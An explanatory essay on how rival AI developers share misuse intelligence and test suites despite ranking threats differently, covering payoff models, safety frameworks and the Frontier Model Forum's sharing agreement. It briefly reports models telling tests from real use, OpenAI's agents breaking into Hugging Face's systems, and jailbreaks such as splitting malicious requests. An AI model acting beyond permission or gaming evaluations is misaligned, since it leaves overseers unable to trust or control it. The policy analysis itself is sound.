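# How competing AI developers cooperate against misuse when they rank threats differently

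## Why rivals share misuse risks, and how different priorities can help or hurt

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies develop large AI models that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most people ask these models for harmless things, but a few want help breaking into computer networks, defrauding strangers, spreading propaganda under false names or making weapons. Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, as distinct from the risk that a model does damage nobody asked for.

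AI developers compete for customers, but they also attract many of the same misusers. A fraudster whom one company turns away can open an account with another, or download an openly available model and run it on their own computer. This gives the companies a reason to help each other, and they have sometimes exchanged information about misusers and tested one another's models. But they disagree about which misuse matters most. Each developer has a threat ranking, an order of priority that shows in what its policies track and where it focuses its testing, and the published policies differ.

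Disagreement about which threats matter most can sometimes make cooperation harder, but two developers who worry about different threats may also have more to offer each other than two who worry about the same ones. Once we know what a developer does about misuse, simple arithmetic shows when each effect is larger.

### What a developer does about misuse

Work against misuse begins with a threat model, a specific account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and what the AI model adds. "Criminals could use AI for fraud" is too vague to test. A usable threat model might describe a scam office where a chatbot writes the advertisements, translates between Chinese-speaking managers and Indonesian-speaking staff, and helps sustain hundreds of fake romances at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a real network much like this, very likely based in Cambodia.

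The model's contribution is the hardest part to determine, because the scammers could have hired translators. Developers call this contribution uplift. Anthropic defined it in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without, and looked for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

A developer uses its threat models to decide what to test before it releases a new model. A test suite for hacking might consist of practice networks to break into, and one for biology might pose laboratory problems that stop beginners. Testers also look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. It often includes capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises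 stronger safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

Tests seldom settle whether a model has a dangerous ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker finding than showing that they would. Testing has also become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

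A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones, and they may limit who can use the most sensitive abilities. But many requests are innocent or harmful depending on who sends them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives translating a text, modifying code and creating a website as examples of this "gray zone". Russian-speaking malware developers worked within it. ChatGPT refused their openly malicious requests, so they asked for separate pieces of code, which they probably assembled elsewhere.

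For this reason, developers watch how an account behaves over time as well as what it asks on one occasion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a routine in which investigators pick up suspicious activity from detection tools, outside partners or public sources, work out what the person was doing, and identify them where the evidence allows. They then ban the accounts and use what they found to improve the classifiers and policies. When relevant, they also share threat intelligence (information about who is misusing a service and how) with governments, partners and the public.

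Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and says it included only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Some bans are mistaken. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, of which about 1,700 succeeded. Bans can also fail to stop a determined misuser, who can carry on with somebody else's credentials. Anthropic reported that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters ran further attacks for roughly three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim.

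### Shared misusers and the collective action problem

A ban at one company has no effect at the others. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding misusers who seemed to use several companies' models. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for malware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access), and asked it what else they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A Russian propaganda operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be for a different AI video model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

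In the most telling case, OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called A2Z in 2024, and the next year its direct rival Anthropic exposed an operation on its own service. Details in Anthropic's public report let OpenAI link that operation to the same actor. Nobody can tell from such reports how often misusers move between services, because companies choose which cases to publish and each sees only part of the activity. OpenAI could not confirm, for instance, whether the phishing group later used DeepSeek.

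Even if misuse is bad for everyone, AI companies don't protect their models as well as they can, partly because they bear little of the harm. Fraud, for example, mostly hurts other people, while preventing it means slower releases, extra staff and annoyed customers for the developer. Competition adds to the difficulty. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI safety can become a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it would benefit from holding back.

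In their model two companies each choose whether to cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, or to defect. Let *p* be the probability that the first company gives to the second one cooperating. Then the first company should cooperate when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)*·b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)*·d*

where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it holds back while the other cooperates, and *d* if both hold back. One can read off what favours cooperation. Trust does (a higher *p*), and so does a bigger gain from working together (*a*) or a smaller loss from cooperating alone (a higher *b*). It also helps if there is less to win by exploiting the other side (*c*) and if the outcome when everybody holds back is worse (*d*). None of this requires the companies to stop competing on anything else.

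Askell and colleagues expected differing views of risk to hurt cooperation. A company that thinks a danger is small sees little harm in neglecting it. More cautious rivals anticipate this, so they trust the company less and have more to fear from falling behind it. This argument works if companies differ only in how much they worry about risk overall. But when there are several threats, the same company may be relaxed about hacking and strict about biology, so it could agree to do more about hacking if its rivals do more about biology.

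### Dividing the testing

Suppose developers A and B each have the resources to build one test suite. A values a biology suite at 8 and a cyber suite, which tests hacking ability, at 2. B values the biology suite at 2 and the cyber suite at 8. A suite built by the other developer is worth 70% as much to the recipient, because it isn't tailored to the recipient's model and threat models.

Working alone, each developer builds its favourite suite and gets 8. If they swap, A has its own biology suite and B's cyber suite, which comes to 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 9.4, and B gets 9.4 by the same calculation. Both gain without changing how they rank the threats, so A can still think B worries too much about hackers and benefit from B's suite.

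Now suppose both developers rank biology first, at 8, with cyber at 2. If both worked on biology they would duplicate work, so one of them might take on cyber instead. That developer would get 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.6, which is less than the 8 it would get by ignoring the other developer and working on biology, so it refuses unless it is compensated.

| Rankings | Arrangement | Value to A | Value to B |
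|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Each builds its favourite, no swap | 8 | 8 |
| Opposite | Each builds its favourite, then they swap | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Both put biology first | Both build biology, no swap | 8 | 8 |
| Both put biology first | A builds biology, B builds cyber, then they swap | 9.4 | 7.6 |

The refusal leaves the two developers with a combined 16 instead of 17. Askell and colleagues noted that when cooperation increases the total but leaves one side worse off, bargaining over the gains makes cooperation more likely. Here A could give B anything between 0.4 and 1.4, and both would come out ahead. The transfer need not be money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), which is mainly concerned that fear of antitrust law may discourage cooperation, lists shared computing power among the things that AI companies could pool. The developers could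 also take turns with the unpopular suite, for an average of 8.5 each.

The 70% figure matters most when developers rank threats the same way. In that case, the developer who takes cyber gains from the swap only if suites keep more than 75% of their value. With opposite rankings, both developers benefit even if the other's suite is nearly useless, because each builds what it would have built anyway. Real tests may transfer poorly, since a suite can depend on a particular model's tools or on weaknesses that another model does not have. However, an outsider's tests may catch what a company's own testers overlook, a benefit that the arithmetic leaves out and that Felstead gave as a reason for joint testing.

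A threat that both developers rank second can go untested even when a test suite for it would have the highest combined value. If both developers in the example of opposite rankings also value fraud at 6, each still builds a suite for its top threat, and neither tests for fraud. Yet a fraud suite would be worth 6 to its builder and 4.2 to the other developer, a total of 10.2, compared with 9.4 for either of the suites they do build. These totals also exclude the interests of people outside the two companies.

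Even in the favorable case, where the developers' rankings are opposite, a swap needs some trust. Giving a good test suite to a competitor may put the giver at a disadvantage, if only because it saves the competitor work. Suppose the giver loses 0.5 as a result. A completed swap now leaves each developer with 8.9, still better than the 8 each gets without a swap. But a developer that takes the other's suite and withholds its own gets 9.4, and the one it cheated is left with 7.5. In the notation used above, *a* is 8.9, *b* is 7.5, *c* is 9.4 and *d* is 8, so a developer gets 0.5 more by holding back, whatever the value of *p*. In a single exchange between strangers, neither would share. Companies that deal with each other year after year are better placed, as Askell and colleagues observed of such problems generally, because a cheat can expect retaliation.

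The example also depends on honest results. A developer that receives a suite, or a report on how its own model performed, has to trust partly that the other side did the work properly. Someone who has spent months on a product has an obvious motive to leave out the worst findings when they know a competitor will read them.

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, where some scholars worried mostly about present harms and others about much more powerful future systems. Both camps could support more care in publishing research that is open to misuse, the first perhaps because of crime and misinformation, and the second because of what advanced systems might eventually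 make possible.

In their view, the method suits cases where the disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. Rival companies differ somewhat from scholars because they have revenue at stake as well as opinions. But a dispute over whether biology or hacking is the greater danger seems to fit well enough, since it depends on events that have mostly not happened yet.

Stix and Maas acknowledged several drawbacks. Because the parties never examine what divides them, they may not know where their agreement will suddenly stop holding. The agreement is a stopgap, and it can cut short a conversation that would have led to something better. If it is drafted carelessly, the parties may also end up sharing only a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, when they needed a list of tests. A and B's swap at least avoids that last problem, because it concerns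 two specific suites.

### Blocking misusers who can go elsewhere

A developer can know about a threat without blocking it effectively. Suppose developer A ranks a threat high, developer B ranks it low, and 100 misusers each try both models. A's model blocks 90% of them and B's blocks 30%. A misuser fails only if both models block the attempt. If the two sets of safeguards work independently, that happens to 27 of the 100 (0.9 × 0.3 = 27%), and the other 73 succeed.

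Suppose A now makes a great effort and reaches 99%. About 70 misusers still succeed, as they would even if A's safeguards were perfect. If B had gone to 90% instead, with A unchanged, 19 would succeed. Each percentage point A adds stops another 0.3 misusers on average, compared with 0.9 for each point B adds. Unfortunately, A is the developer with the will to improve, because it is the one that cares about this threat.

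For the threat that B ranks first, the figures may well be reversed, with B blocking 90% of attempts and A blocking 30%, so 73 out of 100 again get through. If both developers had spread their effort and blocked 60% on each threat, the average block rate would be the same, but only 64 would get through. More models make the problem worse, and adding a third that blocks 30% to the 90% and 30% pair would let about 92 through.

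Economists would recognise something close to a weakest-link public good, which Jack Hirshleifer analysed in 1983. A public good benefits everybody, including those who did not pay for it, and in the weakest-link version the amount that everybody gets depends on the smallest contribution. Think of a city wall that is only as good as its lowest stretch. The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to the reliability and security of computer systems. Each party *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system holds and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of its own effort *x*ᵢ, so with two parties it tries to maximise

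*v*ᵢ · P(min(*x*₁, *x*₂)) − *c*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ

where P is the probability that the system holds. Effort beyond the other party's level costs money and changes nothing, so nobody goes beyond it. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost ends up setting the level of protection for both.

In this model, if the parties have equal costs and care equally about protection, the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is also the best one for the group. They can still end up each doing little because the other does little, though Varian found that they avoid this if they move in turn and see each other's effort. If they have equal costs but care unequally, they fall short of the best level for the group because that level depends on the average value they place on protection, while the level they choose depends on the lowest.

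Test suites work differently, because everyone who has a copy can use the same good suite. This is closer to what Varian called the best-shot case, in which only the greatest effort counts and the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work. If developer A ranks biology higher and developer B ranks hacking higher, A builds the biology suite and B builds the hacking suite, which is roughly what one would want. Different rankings can therefore help developers share knowledge but also leave a gap in protection.

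The example of the 100 misusers doesn't exactly follow the weakest-link rule, because it assumes that the two blocks are independent. But clumsy misusers may fail everywhere and skilled ones rarely, in which case everyone B stops would also have failed at A. Then 70 succeed, even if A improves to 99%.

By contrast, assuming that everyone A blocks will try B understates the value of A's safeguards. Some people give up after a refusal or lack the skill to set up another model. If all 100 start with A, and only half of those it blocks go on to B, then 41 or 42 succeed. Raising A's block rate to 99% reduces that number to about 36, roughly twice the reduction it achieves when everyone switches. Anything that makes switching harder, such as a warning from A to B about a banned account, makes existing safeguards more valuable.

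A case from October 2025 shows how hard it is to fit real events to these numbers. A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead anyway. The operators may have used a different model; the user's other messages mentioned Chinese models running on the operators' own machines. Or they may have written the plan themselves, in which case better safeguards at a second developer would have made no difference. The campaign seems to have had little effect, as the most popular of its videos that OpenAI found had only four views.

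A's knowledge would help close the gap at B. If A gives B a test suite or a working classifier, protection becomes cheaper for B, which raises B's ratio of benefit to cost, the ratio that holds everyone back in Varian's model. But B would still have to pay to run the classifier and would turn away some honest customers by mistake, to stop a threat it considers minor. Swapping test suites let the two developers avoid arguing about which threat is worse, but asking B to block 90% starts that argument again.

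Varian proposed legal liability as a remedy. A court sets a standard of care, and a party that falls short of it must pay the other's losses when the system fails. If the standard is at the right level, each party does best to meet it as long as the other does. Industries have also tried to set their own standards, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compared the American nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly in part because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

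## How the developers' published policies rank threats

A developer's safety framework is the best public evidence of how the developer ranks threats. The large developers don't publish a ranked list, so readers have to infer the order from which threats have a capability threshold, how much protection each threshold requires, and what the company tests first.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic track

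OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI keeps a list of "research categories", areas it studies but has not set thresholds for.

| Threat | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
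| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | One threshold, plus a lower warning level | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Same thresholds as biological and chemical | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds | One threshold | No threshold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | One threshold, marked exploratory | No threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One threshold |
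| Models that act against their developer's intentions | Research categories | One lower warning level | One threshold |

The last two rows aren't misuse, but they presumably compete with misuse for the same testers and computing power.

The three companies agree most about biology and chemistry, where they all describe a similar threat, someone with some technical training who wants to make a known weapon but lacks the specialist skill. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, if it gives such a novice meaningful help. Anthropic describes people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and Google describes "low to medium resourced actors".

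However, the companies measure the help a model gives against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools that people had in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For its higher threshold, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A test that measures uplift over one baseline may need reworking for a company that uses another, which is one reason a test suite might become less useful when one company passes it to another.

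OpenAI and Anthropic both have a second threshold, above the novice one, for new weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's if it helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without a person. A model reaches Anthropic's if it could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists whom a team with millions of dollars would otherwise have to recruit to make a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Google instead added a lower level, in version 3.1 of its policy, for attacks that would do "significant but not severe" harm.

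The companies differ more on hacking. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, such as by running an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Its upper threshold, Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Google has a single threshold, which covers a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm.

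Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, where very fast progress could upset the balance of power, but Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research.

The security measures each framework recommends also give some indication of how the developer ranks the threats on its list. Google recommends a security level for each threshold, using the think tank RAND's scale for how well a company protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. It recommends level "2+" for all three misuse thresholds, and levels 3 and 4 for the two AI research thresholds. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry put new biological and chemical weapons at roughly level 4, the same as automated research.

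These levels are about protecting models from theft, so Google's "2+" for biological weapons doesn't necessarily mean that it worries less about them than Anthropic does. Google gives a different reason for each "2+". It considers some biological and chemical attacks very hard to defend against, but thinks the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be skilled at theft. For hacking, it expects automated defences to limit the damage if a model is stolen. For manipulation, it expects the harm to come slowly enough for society to respond.

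Other developers mostly choose from the same set of threats. In their February 2025 frameworks, Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, Microsoft added nuclear weapons and advanced autonomy, and Amazon covered the same weapons and hacking categories as Microsoft, plus automated AI research. xAI's August 2025 framework divided risks into malicious use and loss of control. Its unusually concrete target for misuse was that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions.

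In 2025, NVIDIA and Cohere gave more weight to risks that depend on where customers use a model. NVIDIA listed large-scale discrimination alongside hacking, weapons and manipulation. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, gave much of its attention to risks such as insecure code and unlawfully discriminatory decisions. Even a good biology test suite would be of little use to a company with Cohere's priorities.

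### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google kept it

Persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), along with hacking, weapons and model autonomy. A model reached the Critical threshold for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI did so in the same revision that introduced its five criteria for tracking a threat. The threat must be plausible, meaning one can trace a path from the model to the harm, and measurable by tests. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning nobody could have done the same thing at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI credits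 Meta's framework as a partial source for this list.

OpenAI wrote that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole and that the category did not fit its five criteria, but it did not go through the criteria one by one. The difficulty was probably that propaganda usually works slowly, people can answer it, and its effect is hard to measure. The units for measuring severity are also a problem. If a foreign government swung an election with AI-written posts, that would seem severe to most people, but it might cause no deaths and no measurable financial damage.

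In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion needs a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility, particularly for a model as powerful as the one described in the old Critical threshold. He also put the question to OpenAI's model o3 and got a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

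That exchange concerns two different threats. A model that writes thousands of mediocre posts is a cheaper version of something that existed in 2021, so it may well fail the "net new" test. A model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything would pass, and it's hard to see how society could remedy that. OpenAI's reasoning fits the mediocre posts much better, and investigators have mostly found those so far.

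Google, like OpenAI, describes manipulation as a slow harm that social defences can work against, so their views of the facts seem close. But Google treats this as a reason for moderate security, while OpenAI's criteria make it a reason to leave manipulation off its list. Google tracks areas where early research suggests serious risks are most likely to arise, and it can mark a threshold as exploratory when the research is preliminary. OpenAI's only intermediate option is its research categories.

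Two companies may disagree less than their lists of threats suggest. If Google offered OpenAI a good test for manipulation, OpenAI might be glad to have it, even though its framework wouldn't require it to run the test.

OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research categories, though it still considers them dangerous. It explained that the necessary knowledge is largely classified, that materials are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and tests whether they do.

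### What else explains the differences

Companies set different standards for severity. For its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic takes catastrophic risk to mean something on the order of a threat to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Many terrible cyberattacks would not be that severe. Anthropic also says that it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with other concerns in its usage policy and its research on social effects. This probably explains why the policy has no cyber threshold better than any belief that hacking is unimportant.

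The evidence has also changed faster for some threats than for others. When OpenAI published the second version of its policy in April 2025, it believed that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and hacking. Sixteen months later, it suspected that one of its models had reached the highest cyber threshold. The evidence on manipulation has not changed comparably, and Google still calls the research on severe harm from it "nascent". A company that waits for good measurements will therefore tend to rank hacking above manipulation, while one that wants early warning may list both.

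A company's business also affects how it ranks threats. A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download cannot later ban a misuser's account, so it has to settle more questions before release. OpenAI's framework requires testers to account for how a model will be released. If the weights will be public, for example, testers might retrain the model as a misuser would. Google, which releases some open models, reserves the right to accept weaker security when it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks.

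Business models don't explain the disagreement about persuasion well, though. OpenAI runs one of the world's most popular chatbots and has repeatedly caught propagandists using it, so it might have been expected to be the last company to remove the category. Business models explain Cohere's list better, since a bank that buys a model to sort loan applications has an obvious reason to worry about discrimination and much less reason to worry about pathogens.

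### Rankings on paper and in practice

The frameworks don't include budgets, so seeing where a company puts its effort requires looking at what it does with actual models. OpenAI's Astra is the most detailed recent case.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests against a well-protected browser, the model had found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web file. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model's release on September 3, rated it Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

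OpenAI spent much of its safety effort that summer on preventing hacking and far less on the other two categories, though the three look equal in the framework. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks better, and on one set of cyber jailbreak tests Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model.

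Some of this work, however, addressed dangers other than misuse. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training after OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also describes new monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Much of that monitoring looks for a model acting without permission, as happened at Hugging Face, rather than for a criminal giving it orders. The framework's cyber category covers both dangers, so spending on it doesn't measure how much OpenAI cares about hackers in particular.

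The framework may not last much longer. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting it in August because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023. OpenAI's assessment of Astra in September still used the 2025 categories.

Anthropic has worked extensively to counter hacking, although its policy sets no threshold for it. It has studied the accounts it banned for hacking, and it runs Project Glasswing, which gives defenders access to a model that is good at finding software flaws. OpenAI likewise kept investigating propaganda after removing persuasion from its framework.

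The A2Z case is the clearest reason not to read too much into the lists. Anthropic's public report helped OpenAI in that case, although neither company's current framework has a threshold for influence operations. Google's framework has one, but Google calls it exploratory, and having a threshold doesn't show how many people work on the threat.

Still, a formal threshold creates obligations that voluntary work does not. OpenAI has to test each major new model in its tracked categories before release and must have adequate safeguards ready if the model reaches High. But a company could halve a team that hunts for propagandists, however good the team's work, without breaking any promise in its framework.

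### How law brings the lists closer together

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

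OpenAI thus listed manipulation as a risk 13 months after removing persuasion from another of its lists. The European code is almost certainly the reason. It names the same four risks and requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess them, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. OpenAI also kept its earlier criteria. When it announced the new document, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

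The company also uses a much lower threshold for severe harm with regulators than for its own purposes. The legal document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $10 billion and killed nobody would count there, but it would fall well below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

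OpenAI describes three tiers of ability, with examples, for hacking, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of control. It gives no tiers for manipulation, the other risk it lists, and argues that monitoring after release is often a better remedy than testing beforehand. This is reasonable, since a propaganda campaign is visible in the behaviour of many accounts over time, which a test of one conversation would miss. But it means the law has changed OpenAI's list of risks more than its testing.

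OpenAI also describes its approach to manipulation in nearly the same words that Google used in April, including the remark that it "may be substantially changed over time". OpenAI acknowledges that Meta influenced its criteria and that Anthropic influenced the way it reports on capabilities and safeguards. Companies evidently read each other's policies, so publishing a framework is a modest form of cooperation that works even between companies that would never meet to discuss it.

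The law also led Anthropic to cover a threat missing from its own list, in this case hacking. Anthropic addresses its legal obligations in documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the one it wrote for California in December 2025 covers cyberattacks and nuclear threats as well as biological and chemical ones.

Developers and regulators have influenced each other. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Regulators adopted ideas that companies had developed voluntarily, then issued a common list that includes items some of those companies had left out.

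A common list helps cooperation somewhat. Two companies can now exchange information about "harmful manipulation" without first agreeing that it deserves attention, because the code obliges both to assess it. This is the kind of agreement Sunstein described, though a shared heading with no test under it comes close to the vague principle that Stix and Maas warned about. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so not every developer has committed to the list.

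### What comparisons of the frameworks have found

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, is the most systematic comparison. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%.

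Stelling, Murray and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52%, well above the best actual score, if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 already used on each point. The companies were evidently good at different things, so each could learn from the others, much as developers with opposite rankings gain from swapping test suites. But they graded documents, so a company with a good policy and careless staff would score well. The criteria also mostly concern procedure, so the gain to 52% doesn't show that the companies would benefit from adopting each other's priorities.

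The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also assesses companies' conduct in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. xAI and Meta got a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek got an F. These grades depend heavily on the panel's judgement and on what companies choose to disclose.

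The index found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological or cyber terrorism. This finding depends less on the index's grading. The other four developers may have tested more than they published. If they didn't, they had little to offer in a swap of test suites, and someone turned away by the first three could still try to misuse the other four's models.

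## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

OpenAI could use Anthropic's report on the A2Z propagandists because Anthropic had published it. Some findings, such as a working jailbreak, are too dangerous to publish because misusers could copy them before anyone has fixed the problem, so companies have to share them privately. The largest American developers have a standing channel for this at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit.

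Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director described its work to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum also funds research, writes guidance on testing, and has a policy against lobbying.

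The founders wanted the Frontier Model Forum to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks, but this took 20 months. The Forum spent about a year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed. It then published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* in March 2025. All six members signed the agreement.

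### What members can share

The agreement is voluntary and covers large risks to national security and public safety, including CBRN weapons and advanced hacking. It lets members exchange three kinds of information. The examples below are illustrations based on the Forum's more general ones.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | A prompt that gets past a model's refusals |
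| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them | Internet addresses behind a group of fake accounts |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | A new model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself |

Companies can exchange most of this without agreeing on which threat is worst. For example, a jailbreak that hides a dangerous request inside a story might get a model to write malware or explain how to grow a pathogen, so a company that worries mostly about hacking and one that worries mostly about biology both want to know about it. They can fix it for different reasons, much like the people in Sunstein's legal disputes. The shared prompt is also specific enough for each company to test on its own model.

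A list of fake accounts is about equally useful to any company that would ban them. Identifying capabilities of concern depends more on opinion, because someone has to judge that an ability could cause large-scale harm. The Forum gives CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and model autonomy as examples. Some members' safety frameworks have no threshold for nuclear weapons or for hacking, so a member can pass on a finding about a threat that its own framework doesn't track. The examples leave out manipulation, which Google's framework includes. The companies avoided ranking the threats in the agreement, but they had to set some priorities when they chose its scope.

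Fraud and propaganda seem to fall mostly outside the agreement. The Forum defines a threat as involving unauthorized access to models or tampering with them, and a romance scammer who pays for an account and asks for love letters does neither. The Forum was less strict while it was still exploring information-sharing. Its preliminary briefings drew on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which describe many cases of scams and propaganda.

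### How a finding passes from one company to another

The Forum has publicly described part of how its members share findings. If a tester at Anthropic discovers a jailbreak, Anthropic decides whether to share it, because the agreement is voluntary. If it does, the jailbreak goes to the other members through what the Forum calls its legal and technical infrastructure, which is supposed to keep the exchange confidential and within competition law. The Forum wants the jailbreak to reach the teams that build safeguards against that kind of problem. Before this system existed, the process was simpler. For instance, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

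The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of a shared finding, all for safety and security. If Anthropic shared a jailbreak, Microsoft could try it on its own model, use it to improve a classifier, or generate training examples that teach the model to refuse, but could not use it to make a better coding product.

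These limits may make companies more willing to share, because helping a competitor should put them at less of a disadvantage if the competitor is allowed to use the help only for safety. But the limits don't stop a member from taking everybody's findings and offering none of its own.

Outsiders can't tell whether any member does this. The Forum has not published how many items its members exchange, how soon after discovery they share them, who contributes, which safeguards changed as a result, or whether a company that contributes nothing still receives everything. Speed matters because reporting a jailbreak within two days may prevent some misuse, but after two months it may already be widely shared on hacking forums.

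### What the Forum has reported since

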